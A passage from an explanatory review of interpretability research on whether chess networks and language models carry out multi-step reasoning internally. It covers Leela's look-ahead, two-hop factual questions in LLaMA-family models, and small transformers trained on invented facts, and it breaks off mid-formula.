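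In the early layers, replacing the activation had the largest effect at the square where the boards differed. In the late layers, it had the largest effect at the first move's landing square, as expected, because Leela scores a move from the final vectors at its starting and landing squares. In the middle layers, the third move's landing square became important. Replacing the activation there in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. Replacing it at the most influential of the other 61 squares in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

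So in the example, information stored at h4 affects whether Leela moves a knight to g6. One attention head in layer 12 seems to carry much of this information. In this head, the square where the first move lands often attends strongly to the square where the third move lands. Setting that single attention weight to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 weights together.

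Two further results make it less likely that Leela marks h4 only as a weak point in Black's position, without representing any later move. Some of Leela's attention heads follow the moves of a particular piece, attending for example to the squares a knight could reach. When Jenner and colleagues blocked information leaving the third move's landing square in only the heads that match the piece landing there, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking heads for other pieces had little effect. Leela therefore appears to compute what the piece would do once it arrived. Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe that compares the vector at the first move's landing square with the vectors at other squares. It identified the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained network.

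Leela infers the third move, which may never be played, and uses it to choose its present move. This goes beyond an internal board, which describes only what has already happened in the game.

The intervention is weaker than a swap, though, because it usually showed only that the correct move became less likely, without a prediction of which move would replace it. The effects were also much stronger when the opponent captured on the square where the first move landed, which happened in 83% of the selected puzzles. In the remaining puzzles, the layer-12 connection mattered less than the rest of that head.

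### Longer lines and competing moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves. The fifth move often affected Leela's choice of first move, while the seventh seemed close to the limit of what Leela represents. The layer-12 head also carried information from the fifth move's landing square, and it responded to similar arrangements of squares whether they came earlier or later in the sequence.

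Cruz also collected 609 puzzles in which Leela gave two good first moves roughly equal probability. Disrupting the landing square of the third move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other line. This test comes closer to a swap, since one can predict which move should become more likely.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) breaks a newer Leela network down into features, units that respond to recognisable concepts. In one position, White's queen can give checkmate by capturing on h7, which Black's rook does not defend. A feature for the rook's defensive coverage was active on g7 but not on h7. When Lin and colleagues copied its activation to h7, several later features connected with a queen attack switched off, and the probability the network assigned to the mating move fell from 28.75%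 to 9.32%. Changing one feature therefore altered others in a way that fits what they represent, although this is a case study of a single position.

### Search or familiar patterns?

In chess programming, search means generating several lines of play, evaluating where they lead and choosing between them. Jenner and colleagues claim only that Leela looks ahead along one line. Cruz's experiment adds a second line, but he says he cannot tell whether Leela is planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching.

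*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) explains that Leela's network learns to predict how often the search program explored each move. The network could do this by carrying out a small search of its own or by learning which features of a position usually go with the moves the search explored most, so its training doesn't show which of these it does.

Sandmann and colleagues' main finding counts against the idea that an internal search decides the move. They applied a version of the logit lens to Leela and found thousands of puzzles in which a middle layer favoured the correct move but the final output did not. Jenner and colleagues' tests gave similar results on these puzzles, so the look-ahead was still working. Yet nearly half of the solutions ended in checkmate, and a program that had found a forced mate by searching should not drop it for a quiet move.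 The late layers seem to favour safe play. When Sandmann and colleagues steered the activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats, Leela solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

Lin and colleagues' results also suggest that the network does little to compare lines of play directly. The features that mattered most for its two leading moves overlapped by only about 7%, and the features for one move affected each other much more than they affected those for the other move. The network may assess the moves largely in parallel and compare them only when it turns their scores into probabilities.

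Tests on unfamiliar positions provide some indirect evidence from a different kind of chess transformer, which has 270 million parameters and uses no search program. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) found that such a model followed the rules and chose good moves in positions very unlike its training data. It was weaker than chess engines that use search at Chess960, a variant with shuffled starting positions. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports that another model of this size falls from a rating of 2750 to near amateur level on that variant. Such a drop suggests heavy reliance on familiar patterns, but a model that looked ahead could also play worse if it could no longer judge the positions its planned moves led to.

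Leela probably represents a few promising continuations, and learned preferences also affect its choice of move. This is much less than a chess engine that searches would do, but the interaction criterion doesn't require search. Even if Leela has learned the knight sacrifice as a pattern, that pattern includes a rook move that has not yet been played, and information about that move reaches the knight's landing square through a connection that researchers can cut.

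## Two-hop questions answered without writing the middle step

Large language models learn from general text, so their intermediate variables are more likely to be people, places or dates than board positions. The standard test is the two-hop question, which chains two facts. To complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", a person would first identify the singer, Stevie Wonder, and then recall that his mother was called Lula. Stevie Wonder is the bridge entity, the middle item that the question doesn't name. A model that learnt both facts in ordinary training could chain them in one forward pass, or it could have learnt a direct link between the song and the name Lula.

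### Recalling Stevie Wonder

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, tested the two hops separately. They built 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and ran them on the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter versions of LLaMA-2, an open language model from Meta.

For the first hop, they applied the logit lens to the residual stream at the end of the phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'". At each layer they recorded the log probability of the first token of "Stevie Wonder", which they called the entity recall score. They compared this score with the score on an altered prompt, which either replaced the song with "Thriller", sung by Michael Jackson, or changed the relation to give "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". If the model computes the singer's identity, the original prompt should give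 the higher score. By chance, it would do so half the time.

Changing the relation is the better control. A song title might lead the model to retrieve the singer's name whatever the question asks, but both prompts contain the title, so any difference in the results must depend on the relation.

For the second hop, Yang and colleagues looked at whether the model uses what it recalls. If it does, then the more strongly it recalls Stevie Wonder, the more its answer should resemble its answer to "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". With p and q for the probabilities that the model gives to the next token after the two prompts, they measured the resemblance as

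C = −½ [H(p, q) + H(q, p)]

where H is the cross-entropy, which is large when one set of probabilities neglects words that the other favours. This works even if the model has the mother's name wrong, since it should then make the same mistake on both prompts.

They changed the activation x in the direction that raises the recall score R fastest, x → x + α ∂R/∂x, and checked whether C begins to rise as α increases from zero. Chance is again 50%, which they confirmed with a randomly initialised model. The table gives the share of prompts that passed each test at each model's best layer.

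| Model | First hop, song changed | First hop, relation changed | Second hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 71% | 63% | 64% |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 72% | 64% | 65% |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 78% | 76% | 61% |

The larger models were better at the first hop but no better at the second. Both tests succeeded together on at most 46% of prompts in the smallest model, compared with 25% expected by chance.

The results vary widely between types of question. The 70B model passed the first-hop test on more than 80% of prompts for 34 of the 52 types when the song (or its equivalent) changed, and for 38 when the relation changed. It passed the second-hop test that often for only five types. One of these asks for the president of a country identified by its national anthem. On those questions, the model passed the first test every time and the second 82% of the time. For this type at least, the model seems to identify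 the country and then make some use of it.

The second test is much weaker than replacing Stevie Wonder with Michael Jackson, which should make the model name Jackson's mother, Katherine. It shows only which way the answer starts to move when recall rises by a tiny amount, and that movement may be far too small to change the answer. Yang and colleagues were looking for a route from the singer to the mother, possibly one of several, and they say it need not be the one that mostly determines the output. They also examined one layer at a time, so their figures could understate how often models chain the facts.

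### Why a right answer proves little

A model can often answer two-hop questions correctly without representing the bridge entity, so a simple count of correct answers doesn't show that it did. For example, one question might ask which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge entity is 1984, and the answer is the United States. But Johansson is American, and many web pages mention her together with the United States, so a model could easily produce the right answer without representing 1984. It could also guess the United States because that is a common answer to questions about countries.

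A direct association of this kind is a shortcut, like an entry in the flat table of cities and questions. Yang and colleagues point out that shortcuts also make a model's knowledge harder to correct, because correcting one of the two facts leaves a separately stored answer unchanged.

The easiest way to check whether a model is using a shortcut is to delete part of the question and see if it still gives the same answer. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) applied this check to 82,020 questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. A question was discarded if the model still gave the answer to "The spouse of the performer is", which suggests that it was guessing a famous name, or to "The spouse of Imagine is", which suggests a link between the song and Ono. This removed 10% to 14% of the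 questions, depending on the model. The check can't detect that a model has stored the answer to the complete question, because deleting any part might stop the model from retrieving it.

Several members of Yang's group ran a stricter test in a later study. They excluded questions whose first and last entities might have appeared together in the training text. In the Johansson question, for example, a model might have seen her name near "United States". They also excluded questions that a model might guess correctly. Of the remaining questions, they counted only those for which the model knew both separate facts, and measured how often it could combine them without writing anything down.

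The best models succeeded about 80% of the time when the bridge entity was a country, but only about 5% of the time when it was a year. They did far better when they could write out a chain of thought, so the failures weren't due to missing facts or to an inability to connect them. Once a model has written "1984", the rest is an ordinary one-hop question about the Olympics.

The figure for countries is good evidence against a flat table, because a model that has never seen the first and last entities together is unlikely to have stored a link between them. Similarly, Othello-GPT could not have stored games with an opening that Li and colleagues withheld from its training. The figure for years shows that success on one kind of question doesn't imply a general ability to chain facts. However, strict filtering removes many questions on which a model may well use the bridge entity, so these percentages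 don't measure how often models do so on the familiar questions that people tend to ask.

### Where the two hops happen

Biran and colleagues looked for the layers where each hop takes place. For each of six open models, they collected two sets of questions. In the first set, the model gave the correct bridge entity and final answer. In the second, it answered both one-hop questions correctly but failed on the two-hop question.

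The researchers read the activations with Patchscopes, a method that uses the model's own output to describe what an activation contains. They wrote a separate prompt of names and short descriptions, starting with "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East" and ending with a placeholder, x. They then replaced the activation at x with the one they were studying and had the model continue the text. If the continuation mentioned John Lennon, they counted the activation as encoding him.

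This method can find an entity in early layers, where the logit lens often misses it, but it makes false positives more likely. The copied activation may pass through many more layers, which could complete an inference that the original forward pass had only begun. Biran and colleagues also tried every possible layer of the second prompt, with three continuations each time, and counted a single success as enough.

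The bridge entity was readable at the last token of "Imagine" in 46% to 75% of correctly answered questions, depending on the model. The final answer was readable at the end of the prompt in 71% to 86% of them. The table gives the average layer at which each first became readable. The last two columns come from a separate experiment, described below, on questions the models answered incorrectly.

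| Model | Layers | Bridge entity | Final answer | Failures repaired at "Imagine" | Failures repaired at end of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 16.2 | 41% | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 16.9 | 32% | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 13.5 | 39% | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 30.7 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 14.1 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 13.5 | 63% | 62% |

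The bridge entity comes first in every model, as expected if the model works it out and then uses it. The averages include only cases where the method found the entity, so the two columns don't cover exactly the same questions.

Biran and colleagues also blocked the last position from attending to "Imagine" in seven neighbouring layers at a time. They combined this with two ways of reading the activations and detected important information moving between those positions in at least 78% of correctly answered questions, mostly in the middle layers. Blocking attention is an intervention, but it doesn't separate the two explanations, because a shortcut from "Imagine" to Yoko Ono would also need information about "Imagine" to reach the last position.

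### A bridge entity that arrives too late

A model that stores both facts can still fail to combine them, which Biran and colleagues attribute to the order of the layers. When the prompt is "The spouse of John Lennon is", the name is present from the start, so every layer can use it. In the two-hop question, the model must first compute the name. By the time that information reaches the end of the prompt, the layers that store facts about Lennon's marriage may already have run, and a forward pass can't return to them. The model would then need a second copy of the fact in its later layers.

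The timing offers some support for this. In LLaMA 3 8B, the bridge entity first became readable at layer 8.9 on average in the successes and layer 11.9 in the failures. It appeared later in the failures for four of the six models, and slightly earlier for LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B.

Back-patching tests the idea by running each failed question twice. An activation from a later layer in the first run is inserted at the same position in an earlier layer in the second run. This lets the earlier layers use information that first became available after they had run. Back-patching produced the correct answer in 32% to 66% of the failures.

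These percentages come from a lenient criterion, which counts a question as repaired if any pair of layers works. A 40-layer model has 780 such pairs. The researchers had no rule for choosing the right pair in advance, and they don't recommend the method for practical use. Even so, the method adds no new facts to the model, and a random disturbance would rarely turn a wrong name into the right one. The repairs therefore suggest that in many failures the model contained the knowledge it needed but could not retrieve it in time. They are weaker evidence about what the activation carried, which could have been a representation of John Lennon or a partly formed representation of Yoko Ono that became stronger the second time through the layers.

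In *Back Attention*, Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025) found a different obstacle when the question has another word order. In "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", both relations come before the song. In "Mozart's mother's spouse is", the model processes "mother's" before "spouse", so the activations at "mother's" are the same as they would be if the text had continued "Mozart's mother is".

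In this shorter prompt, the last layers at "mother's" prepare to produce the name of Mozart's mother, Maria. They do the same in the two-hop question, where that name is the wrong answer. Yu and colleagues tested LLaMA 2 7B on 568 questions about people, comparing the correct answer with two wrong ones. The model preferred the correct person (Mozart's father, Leopold, in the Mozart example) in 52.3% of cases and the bridge entity (Maria) in 42.4%. In the remaining 5.3%, it preferred the answer that results from skipping the first relation (Mozart's own wife, Constanze).

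They explained the failures by tracing which layers and positions raised each name's score. In one-hop questions, the model gathers general information about a person in roughly layers 7 to 20, then combines it with the relation between layer 20 and the final layer, 31. In the failed two-hop questions, information about Maria reached the end of the prompt only at around layer 28. The few remaining layers raised the score of "Leopold", but they raised the score of "Maria" more.

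Their account partly agrees with that of Biran and colleagues, since in both the model identifies the bridge entity late. Here, however, the model does begin the second hop, but it represents the middle step so strongly that it outputs that step as the answer. This case is useful for the interaction criterion because it shows that an intermediate variable can affect the output in the wrong way. If "Maria" simply causes the model to output "Maria", the variable has an effect but has not combined with "spouse" to produce "Leopold".

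Yu and colleagues then modified the architecture so that lower layers could use activations from higher layers at other positions. A one-layer network with this change, trained from scratch on arithmetic, performed as well as an ordinary two-layer network. The change also improved four existing language models on five reasoning datasets. These results fit their diagnosis, but the change might also help for other reasons, since it gives the model an extra route for information.

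### Final answers that appear before the bridge

The usual view, based mostly on evidence from two-hop questions, is that the bridge entity appears in early layers and the answer in later ones. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this order holds for longer chains. They used questions with two, three and four hops, and kept those where the model answered the whole question and each separate step correctly. Like Biran and colleagues, they read the activations with Patchscopes.

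Liu and colleagues found that, in Llama 3 8B, the order in which the first bridge entity and the final answer became readable depended on the length of the chain. They read the bridge entity where the question names its subject, and the answer at the end of the prompt. On two-hop questions, the bridge entity became readable at layer 4.6 on average and the answer at layer 10.1. On three-hop questions, the averages were 4.1 and 4.6. On four-hop questions, the answer came first, at layer 4.2, and the bridge entity followed at layer 5.6. They call this layer-order inversion.

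Individual questions show a more gradual change from short to long chains than the averages, which suggest a clear break. Among questions where both entities were readable, the final answer came first in 37% of two-hop, 46% of three-hop and 70% of four-hop cases, so even two-hop questions don't always follow the standard order.

Some of these inversions may be measurement errors. Liu and colleagues note that Patchscopes can produce common names, such as countries and cities, almost at random when it reads shallow layers, and these sometimes match the correct answer by chance. They repeated the analysis after discarding the 90% of continuations least similar to the question. The four-hop answer still came first in Llama 3, but by as little as 0.2 layers with one version of the filter. The other model they tested, GPT-J, didn't show the inversion in its four-hop averages.

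One proposed explanation for this finding is that the model works by recall and extraction. In the shallow layers, it retrieves many facts that the words so far make likely, at several positions at once. These can include the final answer before the model has worked out the steps that lead to it. Attention in the deeper layers then selects the facts that fit the question. On this account, the familiar sequence from bridge entity to answer is just the most common pattern of recall. A shortcut occurs when the model uses an early candidate directly. A chain of thought helps because each written step makes the right facts easier to retrieve.

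The account also offers another explanation for back-patching. Putting a later activation into an earlier layer might strengthen early recall of the answer without the model repeating the second hop. Liu and colleagues found that the later entities in the chain were harder to read in failed questions than in successful ones, as their explanation predicts. Biran and colleagues' experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations because it measured only whether the model answered correctly.

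Liu and colleagues also tested whether the early answer affects the output. They ran each question a second time with noise added to the representation of its subject, then copied single activations from this noisy run into the normal one and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell. In GPT-J, replacing shallow activations at the end of the prompt lowered the probability more than replacing those at the subject, especially on longer questions. In Llama 3, the effect was much weaker at the end of the prompt than at the subject.

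This makes the inversion weaker evidence against the usual account. Early recall had its strongest effect in GPT-J, where the average order was not inverted. In Llama 3, where the inversion was clearest, early activations at the end of the prompt mattered much less. The early answer in Llama 3 may be little more than one of many candidates, and the main computation may still depend on what the model works out from the subject.

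Still, the result means that researchers can't infer that a model used a bridge entity just because they found it in an earlier layer than the answer, since the order varies between questions and the two may develop side by side. Liu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models still answered some multi-hop questions after researchers had removed the first fact in the chain, so the models must have had some way to reach those answers without it.

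### Do longer chains use more layers?

If a model solves one step and passes the result to later layers for the next, questions with more steps should need more layers. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) tested this mainly in Llama 3.1 70B. They skipped each layer in turn and measured how much this changed later layers' computations for future tokens. They then averaged the layer numbers, weighted by the size of each layer's effect. This average should rise with the number of steps if the model uses deeper layers for longer chains, but they found no evidence that it did on questions from the same collection that Liu and colleagues later used.

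They also found a sharp change halfway through the network, after which layers had little effect on each other's computations and mostly adjusted the probabilities of words the model already favoured. In one two-hop example on the 8B model, erasing the information at each token in turn gave less clear results than it did for arithmetic, but the second half of the network again seemed to do no useful work on the problem.

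This counts against the idea that each additional hop occupies a later block of layers, and it is harder to reconcile with a four-hop chain than with a two-hop one. In Biran and colleagues' experiments, the final answer first became readable at about the midpoint of the network or earlier in all six models, so both hops could happen in the first half. The later layers could then make the answer more probable without adding another step. A weighted average might also miss a short sequence of operations in a few attention heads, particularly if most of the model's layers run similarly on every question.

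Parallel recall would explain the result more directly, because a model that retrieves several parts of the chain at once doesn't need extra layers for each part. But not all transformers can answer such questions this way. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues trained small models from scratch on controlled facts and found that the number of layers required grew linearly with the number of hops.

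Newer models can follow longer chains than any that Biran, Liu or Csordás and their colleagues examined. *Think Fast* (2026), which measures what frontier models can do without a chain of thought, includes a test with a variable number of hops. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 achieved more than 50% normalised accuracy on chains of five and six hops. This is a large advance, but it is evidence about stored knowledge only if the model has to retrieve the links from memory rather than read them in the prompt. A correct answer to a six-hop question also doesn't show that the model represented all five intermediate items.

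## Two-hop reasoning in models trained on controlled facts

Researchers who study LLaMA-2 and similar models can discard questions that the models might answer from a memorized link, but they don't know everything in the training data. They can avoid this problem by inventing facts and training a model only on those. If the training data states that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in Showing, but no example mentions Russ together with Showing, the model can't have copied a link between the two. Researchers can also vary the mix of examples and examine the network at intervals during training.

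### Memorising first, composing later

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, invented 2,000 entities and 200 relations. They gave each entity 20 of the relations and linked each of these to a randomly chosen entity, which made 40,000 single facts. A two-hop fact consists of a starting entity, two relations and the answer, such as Barack, "wife", "born in" and 1964 in their illustration. It omits the bridge entity, which in this example is Michelle.

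The model was an eight-layer transformer trained from scratch to predict the last item of each fact. Its training set contained all the single facts and many of the two-hop facts that follow from them. However, 5% of the single facts were reserved, so no two-hop fact in the training set used them.

After about 14,000 training steps, the model got over 99% of its training examples right. It had not yet scored above 9.2% on new combinations of ordinary (unreserved) facts, so it seemed to have memorised the answers. Wang and colleagues kept training on the same examples for about 50 times as long, and accuracy on the new combinations rose to nearly 100%. Improvement this long after a model has fitted its training data is known as grokking. Accuracy on combinations of two reserved facts was still zero after two million steps.

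To see what had changed inside the network, they ran it on a two-hop fact, then again with one input token replaced so that the answer was different. They copied single activations from the second run into the first and recorded how often the output changed. These results, together with the logit lens, showed that the fully trained model works in two stages. By layer 5, the residual stream at the first relation represents the bridge entity, and the stream at the second relation represents that relation. The later layers combine the two to find the answer.

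The model represents the bridge entity at the first relation, where activations can't depend on the second relation because it comes later. It must therefore use the same representation of Michelle whether the question goes on to ask for her birth year or her employer. The 2,000-entry system for cities and states has the same property.

The bridge entity could already be read from layer 5 with the logit lens when the model had only just fitted its training data. Changing the activation had very little effect on the answer at that stage, but the effect grew during the long training that followed. A researcher using only the logit lens could therefore have credited the model with two-step reasoning while it was still mostly producing memorised answers.

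Wang and colleagues explain the change by comparing how much each method has to store. The main experiment had 273,600 two-hop training examples, or 7.2 for each ordinary single fact. A model that memorises must store these as well as the 40,000 single facts, while a model that composes needs at most two copies of the single facts (80,000 entries), one in the lower layers and one in the upper layers. Their training included weight decay, a small penalty on large weights, which favours the method that stores less in the long run. Consistent with this explanation, the change came sooner when they increased the penalty.

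The model also generalised to new combinations of facts sooner when it was trained on more two-hop examples per single fact, which makes memorising less efficient. With 18 per fact, it scored 96.7% on new combinations before it had finished fitting the training set. Adding entities while keeping this ratio fixed did not speed up generalisation.

### Facts that a model can recall but not combine

According to Wang and colleagues, the model failed on the reserved facts because they never served as a second hop during training, so training did not require the model to store the extra copy in its upper layers. When the model failed, layer 5 still represented the correct bridge entity, so the error was in the second hop.

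In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with mixed pairs, in which only one of the two facts was reserved. The table gives the accuracy of a standard network and a modified one, described below.

| First fact | Second fact | Standard network | Network with shared layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | about 100% | 100% |
| Reserved | Ordinary | over 80% | 97% |
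| Ordinary | Reserved | near zero | 97% |
| Reserved | Reserved | near zero | 84% |

A fact that the model has only seen by itself can therefore serve as the first hop, but not the second. Zhang and colleagues, like Wang and colleagues, found the bridge entity at layer 5 on the first relation. They then tested whether the network represents an entity the same way regardless of which fact leads to it. For example, Hay might be both Russ's spouse and somebody else's teacher. They took the layer-5 activation from the fact about the teacher and put it into the question about Russ's spouse. If the two representations of Hay are interchangeable, the model should still answer correctly.

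Early in training, this usually didn't work. Activations from ordinary facts began to work later, at about the time the model learnt to answer new combinations of ordinary facts. Activations from reserved facts began to work after that, at about the time the model learnt to use such facts as a first hop. Random noise in the same place reduced accuracy, so the model's answers depended on the activation there.

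In this test they also took the activation for the second relation from another question with a different answer. Neither transplanted activation could then have contained the final answer, so a model that produced it had to compute it from both. This is good evidence that two internal states act jointly, although a more complete test would insert a different entity and check whether the model gives that entity's answer.

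Zhang and colleagues also found that when the model reads "Hay, birthplace", its lower layers retrieve Showing by layer 5, and the upper layers only have to turn that representation into an output. For single facts, one matrix multiplication could predict the final activation from the one at layer 5 almost perfectly, but this worked much less well on two-hop questions. Blocking attention from the relation's position to "Hay" in layers 6 to 8 hardly affected single facts. On two-hop questions, blocking attention to the bridge entity's position in those layers reduced accuracy to nearly zero. Training on single facts therefore gives the upper layers no practice in looking up facts.

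If this diagnosis is right, the reserved facts should become usable when the upper layers can look them up too. Zhang and colleagues made this possible by having the top half of the network share its weights with the bottom half, so both halves store the same facts. The table's last column shows the result. Elsewhere they report a lower figure, about 60%, for an eight-layer version when both facts were reserved. Wang and colleagues had earlier seen a similar but slower improvement from sharing weights.

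Some tasks don't require a second copy of the facts. Wang and colleagues trained the same kind of network to compare two entities, for example by age, and it learnt to compare entities whose ages it had seen only as individual facts, not in comparisons. The network looks up both ages in parallel in its lower layers and compares them in its upper layers. The two ages are intermediate latent variables, and the answer can't be determined from either one alone.

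### Invented facts in larger language models

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on invented facts. They made up 693 trios of a person, a spouse and the spouse's city of birth, such as Russ, Hay and Showing. For 450 trios, the training examples included the two-hop question and its answer, both with and without a chain of thought, to encourage the models to combine facts. For the other 243, the models saw only the two separate facts.

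The models recalled the individual facts very well and could usually say where a person's spouse was born if they wrote out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. In the two open models, where the researchers could also measure probabilities, the correct city was about as probable as a city taken at random from another question.

One possible cause of the failure was that the models had stored the facts in the wrong order. To test this, Balesni and colleagues retrained Llama 3 so that only its lower layers could learn who is married to whom, and only its higher layers could learn where the spouses were born. Accuracy hardly changed. They had some reason to expect this, since facts stored at random would be in the right order about half the time, and the original accuracy was far below 50%. They also tried rewarding the model for representing the spouse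 at layer 10. It learnt to do this for the training questions but not for new ones.

The experiments on small networks suggest another explanation. The test questions combined two facts that the models had never used in a two-hop answer, as in the last row of the table. Training also did little to encourage composition, because each trio provided only one two-hop fact for every two single facts. Balesni and colleagues list this ratio as a limitation. Wang and colleagues used more than seven two-hop facts for each single fact.

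The models did better in two easier settings. In one, both facts about a trio always appeared in the same training document. Llama 3 then answered some two-hop questions without writing the middle step, but Balesni and colleagues point out that "Russ" might have become a direct predictor of "Showing". When they separated the two facts with facts about ten other trios, accuracy fell back to chance. In the other, both facts were in the prompt, so the model didn't have to retrieve either from memory.

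Balesni and colleagues got their most interesting result by mixing invented and real facts. They taught Llama 3 that Scala is the favourite programming language of a fictional person, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, then asked who created her favourite language. The model already knew that Martin Odersky created Scala. Across 17 small datasets of this kind, it recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly without writing out any steps. No document could have linked Nadia to Odersky, and the researchers regard the result as definitive evidence of two-hop reasoning.

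They were surprised that one real fact made so much difference. Zhang and colleagues' table suggests a likely reason. In all 17 datasets, the invented fact came first and the real fact second. The real facts had probably appeared in many combinations in the model's original training data, so these questions resemble the case in the table's second row, where the standard network succeeded. If this explanation is right, questions with a real first fact and an invented second one should be much harder.

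### The same entity as an output and as an input

Balesni and colleagues suggest a more specific reason for the failures with two invented facts. A model learns to produce "Hay" as the answer to one question and to read "Hay" in another, and the representation that helps it produce the name may not help it look up facts about it. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (Lin, Chen and Xu, 2025) studies this mismatch in small models trained only on single facts and keeps every two-hop question for testing.

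Such training doesn't require the two roles to match. If someone replaced "Hay" with a new name in every question but kept it in every answer, the two sets of facts would be about as easy to learn as before, but they would no longer be linked.

Lin and colleagues checked for the link directly. In the same example, this meant taking the activation from which the model produces "Hay" when asked for Russ's spouse, and inserting it in place of "Hay" in the question about Hay's birthplace. The model failed to find the answer. They then added "identity bridge" training examples, in which the model reads a bridge entity and has to output the same entity. After this training, the model could find the answer from the inserted activation, and it could answer two-hop questions without having trained on any. When they kept only some of the identity bridge examples, accuracy closely followed the proportion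 they had kept.

With one first-hop relation, GPT-2 and three newer designs all scored close to 100%. Accuracy fell as the number of first-hop relations rose to nine, when the models had to distinguish nine chains for each starting entity.

This sounds like a model that has learnt to take two steps, but Lin and colleagues conclude that it is mostly a shortcut. Their main evidence is a one-layer network that just adds up a list of scores for each input token:

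score(answer) = W[Russ, answer] + W[spouse, answer] + W[birthplace, answer]

This network has nowhere to compute Hay and then use the result. It can still answer the question, for the following reason:

1. The identity examples and the birthplace facts together teach it to give the token "Hay" high scores for both "Hay" and "Showing".

2. The marriage facts teach it to give "Russ" a high score for "Hay".

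3. Gradient-based training favours weights with a simple shared structure. The simplest solution makes the scores for "Russ" resemble those for "Hay", so "Russ" also acquires a raised score for "Showing".

4. The relation "birthplace" raises the scores of all cities, and "Showing" comes out on top.

Lin and colleagues prove that, for the simplest dataset and enough entities, this network gets every two-hop question right with the identity examples and wrong without them. GPT-2 showed a similar pattern, and its accuracy fell in much the same way on harder datasets.

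This weakens the claim that invented facts rule out shortcuts. The model can't copy a shortcut from its training text, but it may build one as it learns the two facts. Lin and colleagues found signs of this in large language models too. After fine-tuning models on single facts, they tried prompts that left out the middle relation, such as "the novel was born in the city of", which doesn't mention the author. The author's birthplace had become a more probable completion, especially where fine-tuning had turned a wrong two-hop answer into a right one.

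Similarly, learning that Nadia likes Scala may have linked her name to Scala's creator. The 20% success rate shows that the model combined the two facts, but it might have done so during fine-tuning rather than in the forward pass that produced the answer.

Lin and colleagues also pushed GPT-2 towards taking two steps by using smaller initial weights or stronger weight decay. With either change, the activation for "Russ, spouse" moved closer to the activation for "Hay" from layer to layer, and accuracy on the harder datasets improved considerably. Without these changes, the two activations stayed apart.

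An identity bridge doesn't seem to be enough for larger models. Lin and colleagues argue that ordinary training provides something similar, since language models learn to repeat words. The models that Balesni and colleagues tested could presumably repeat "Hay", but they still failed two-hop questions when both facts were invented.

### Three and four hops

The amount of training data a model needs to learn to compose facts rises steeply with the length of the chain. Yao and colleagues divided 500 invented people into five groups and used 20 relations, such as "instructor", each leading from a person in one group to a person in the next. They trained separate GPT-2 models on two-, three- and four-hop questions and tested them on questions the models hadn't seen. The table gives the smallest training set, of those tried, that produced an accuracy above 80%.

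| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 99.9% |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 94.6% |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 100% |

With half as many questions, the three-hop model scored 4.9% and the four-hop model 6.3%. Yao and colleagues describe the growth in the number of questions needed as exponential. That fits the table, but the table covers only three chain lengths, and they didn't look for the smallest two-hop set that would work. In a second dataset with half as many people and relations, three hops required 5 times as many questions as two hops, and four hops required 20 times as many as two.

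The main cause is the number of possible combinations of relations, which multiplies by 20 with each hop. When the researchers allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions, the model learnt four-hop questions from the original 20,000 examples, although it still had to chain four facts. The successful four-hop model can't just be recalling memorised questions and answers, because it had seen only one in eight of the possible questions.

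These questions name the relations before the person, as in "Who is the instructor of the teacher of Jennifer?", so the model can't start following the chain until it reaches the name. Linear probes could decode all the bridge entities at the last token before the answer, but not reliably at earlier tokens. Yao and colleagues replaced the activation at that last token with one from a question whose chain differed in a single entity, to find out where the four-hop model uses each entity.

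When the two chains began with different bridge entities but then met, and so ended in the same answer, replacing the activation reduced the probability of that answer most in the first layer. It had little effect in higher layers, where the model had already reached the entities that the chains share. A difference in the second entity mattered mainly in layers 2 and 3, and differences in later entities mattered in later layers. Because both chains have the same answer, the drop in probability can't come from copying in a wrong answer, so the model must have been using the bridge entity to find the next entity.

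Yao and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the number of layers:

L ≥ k / (8pdH)

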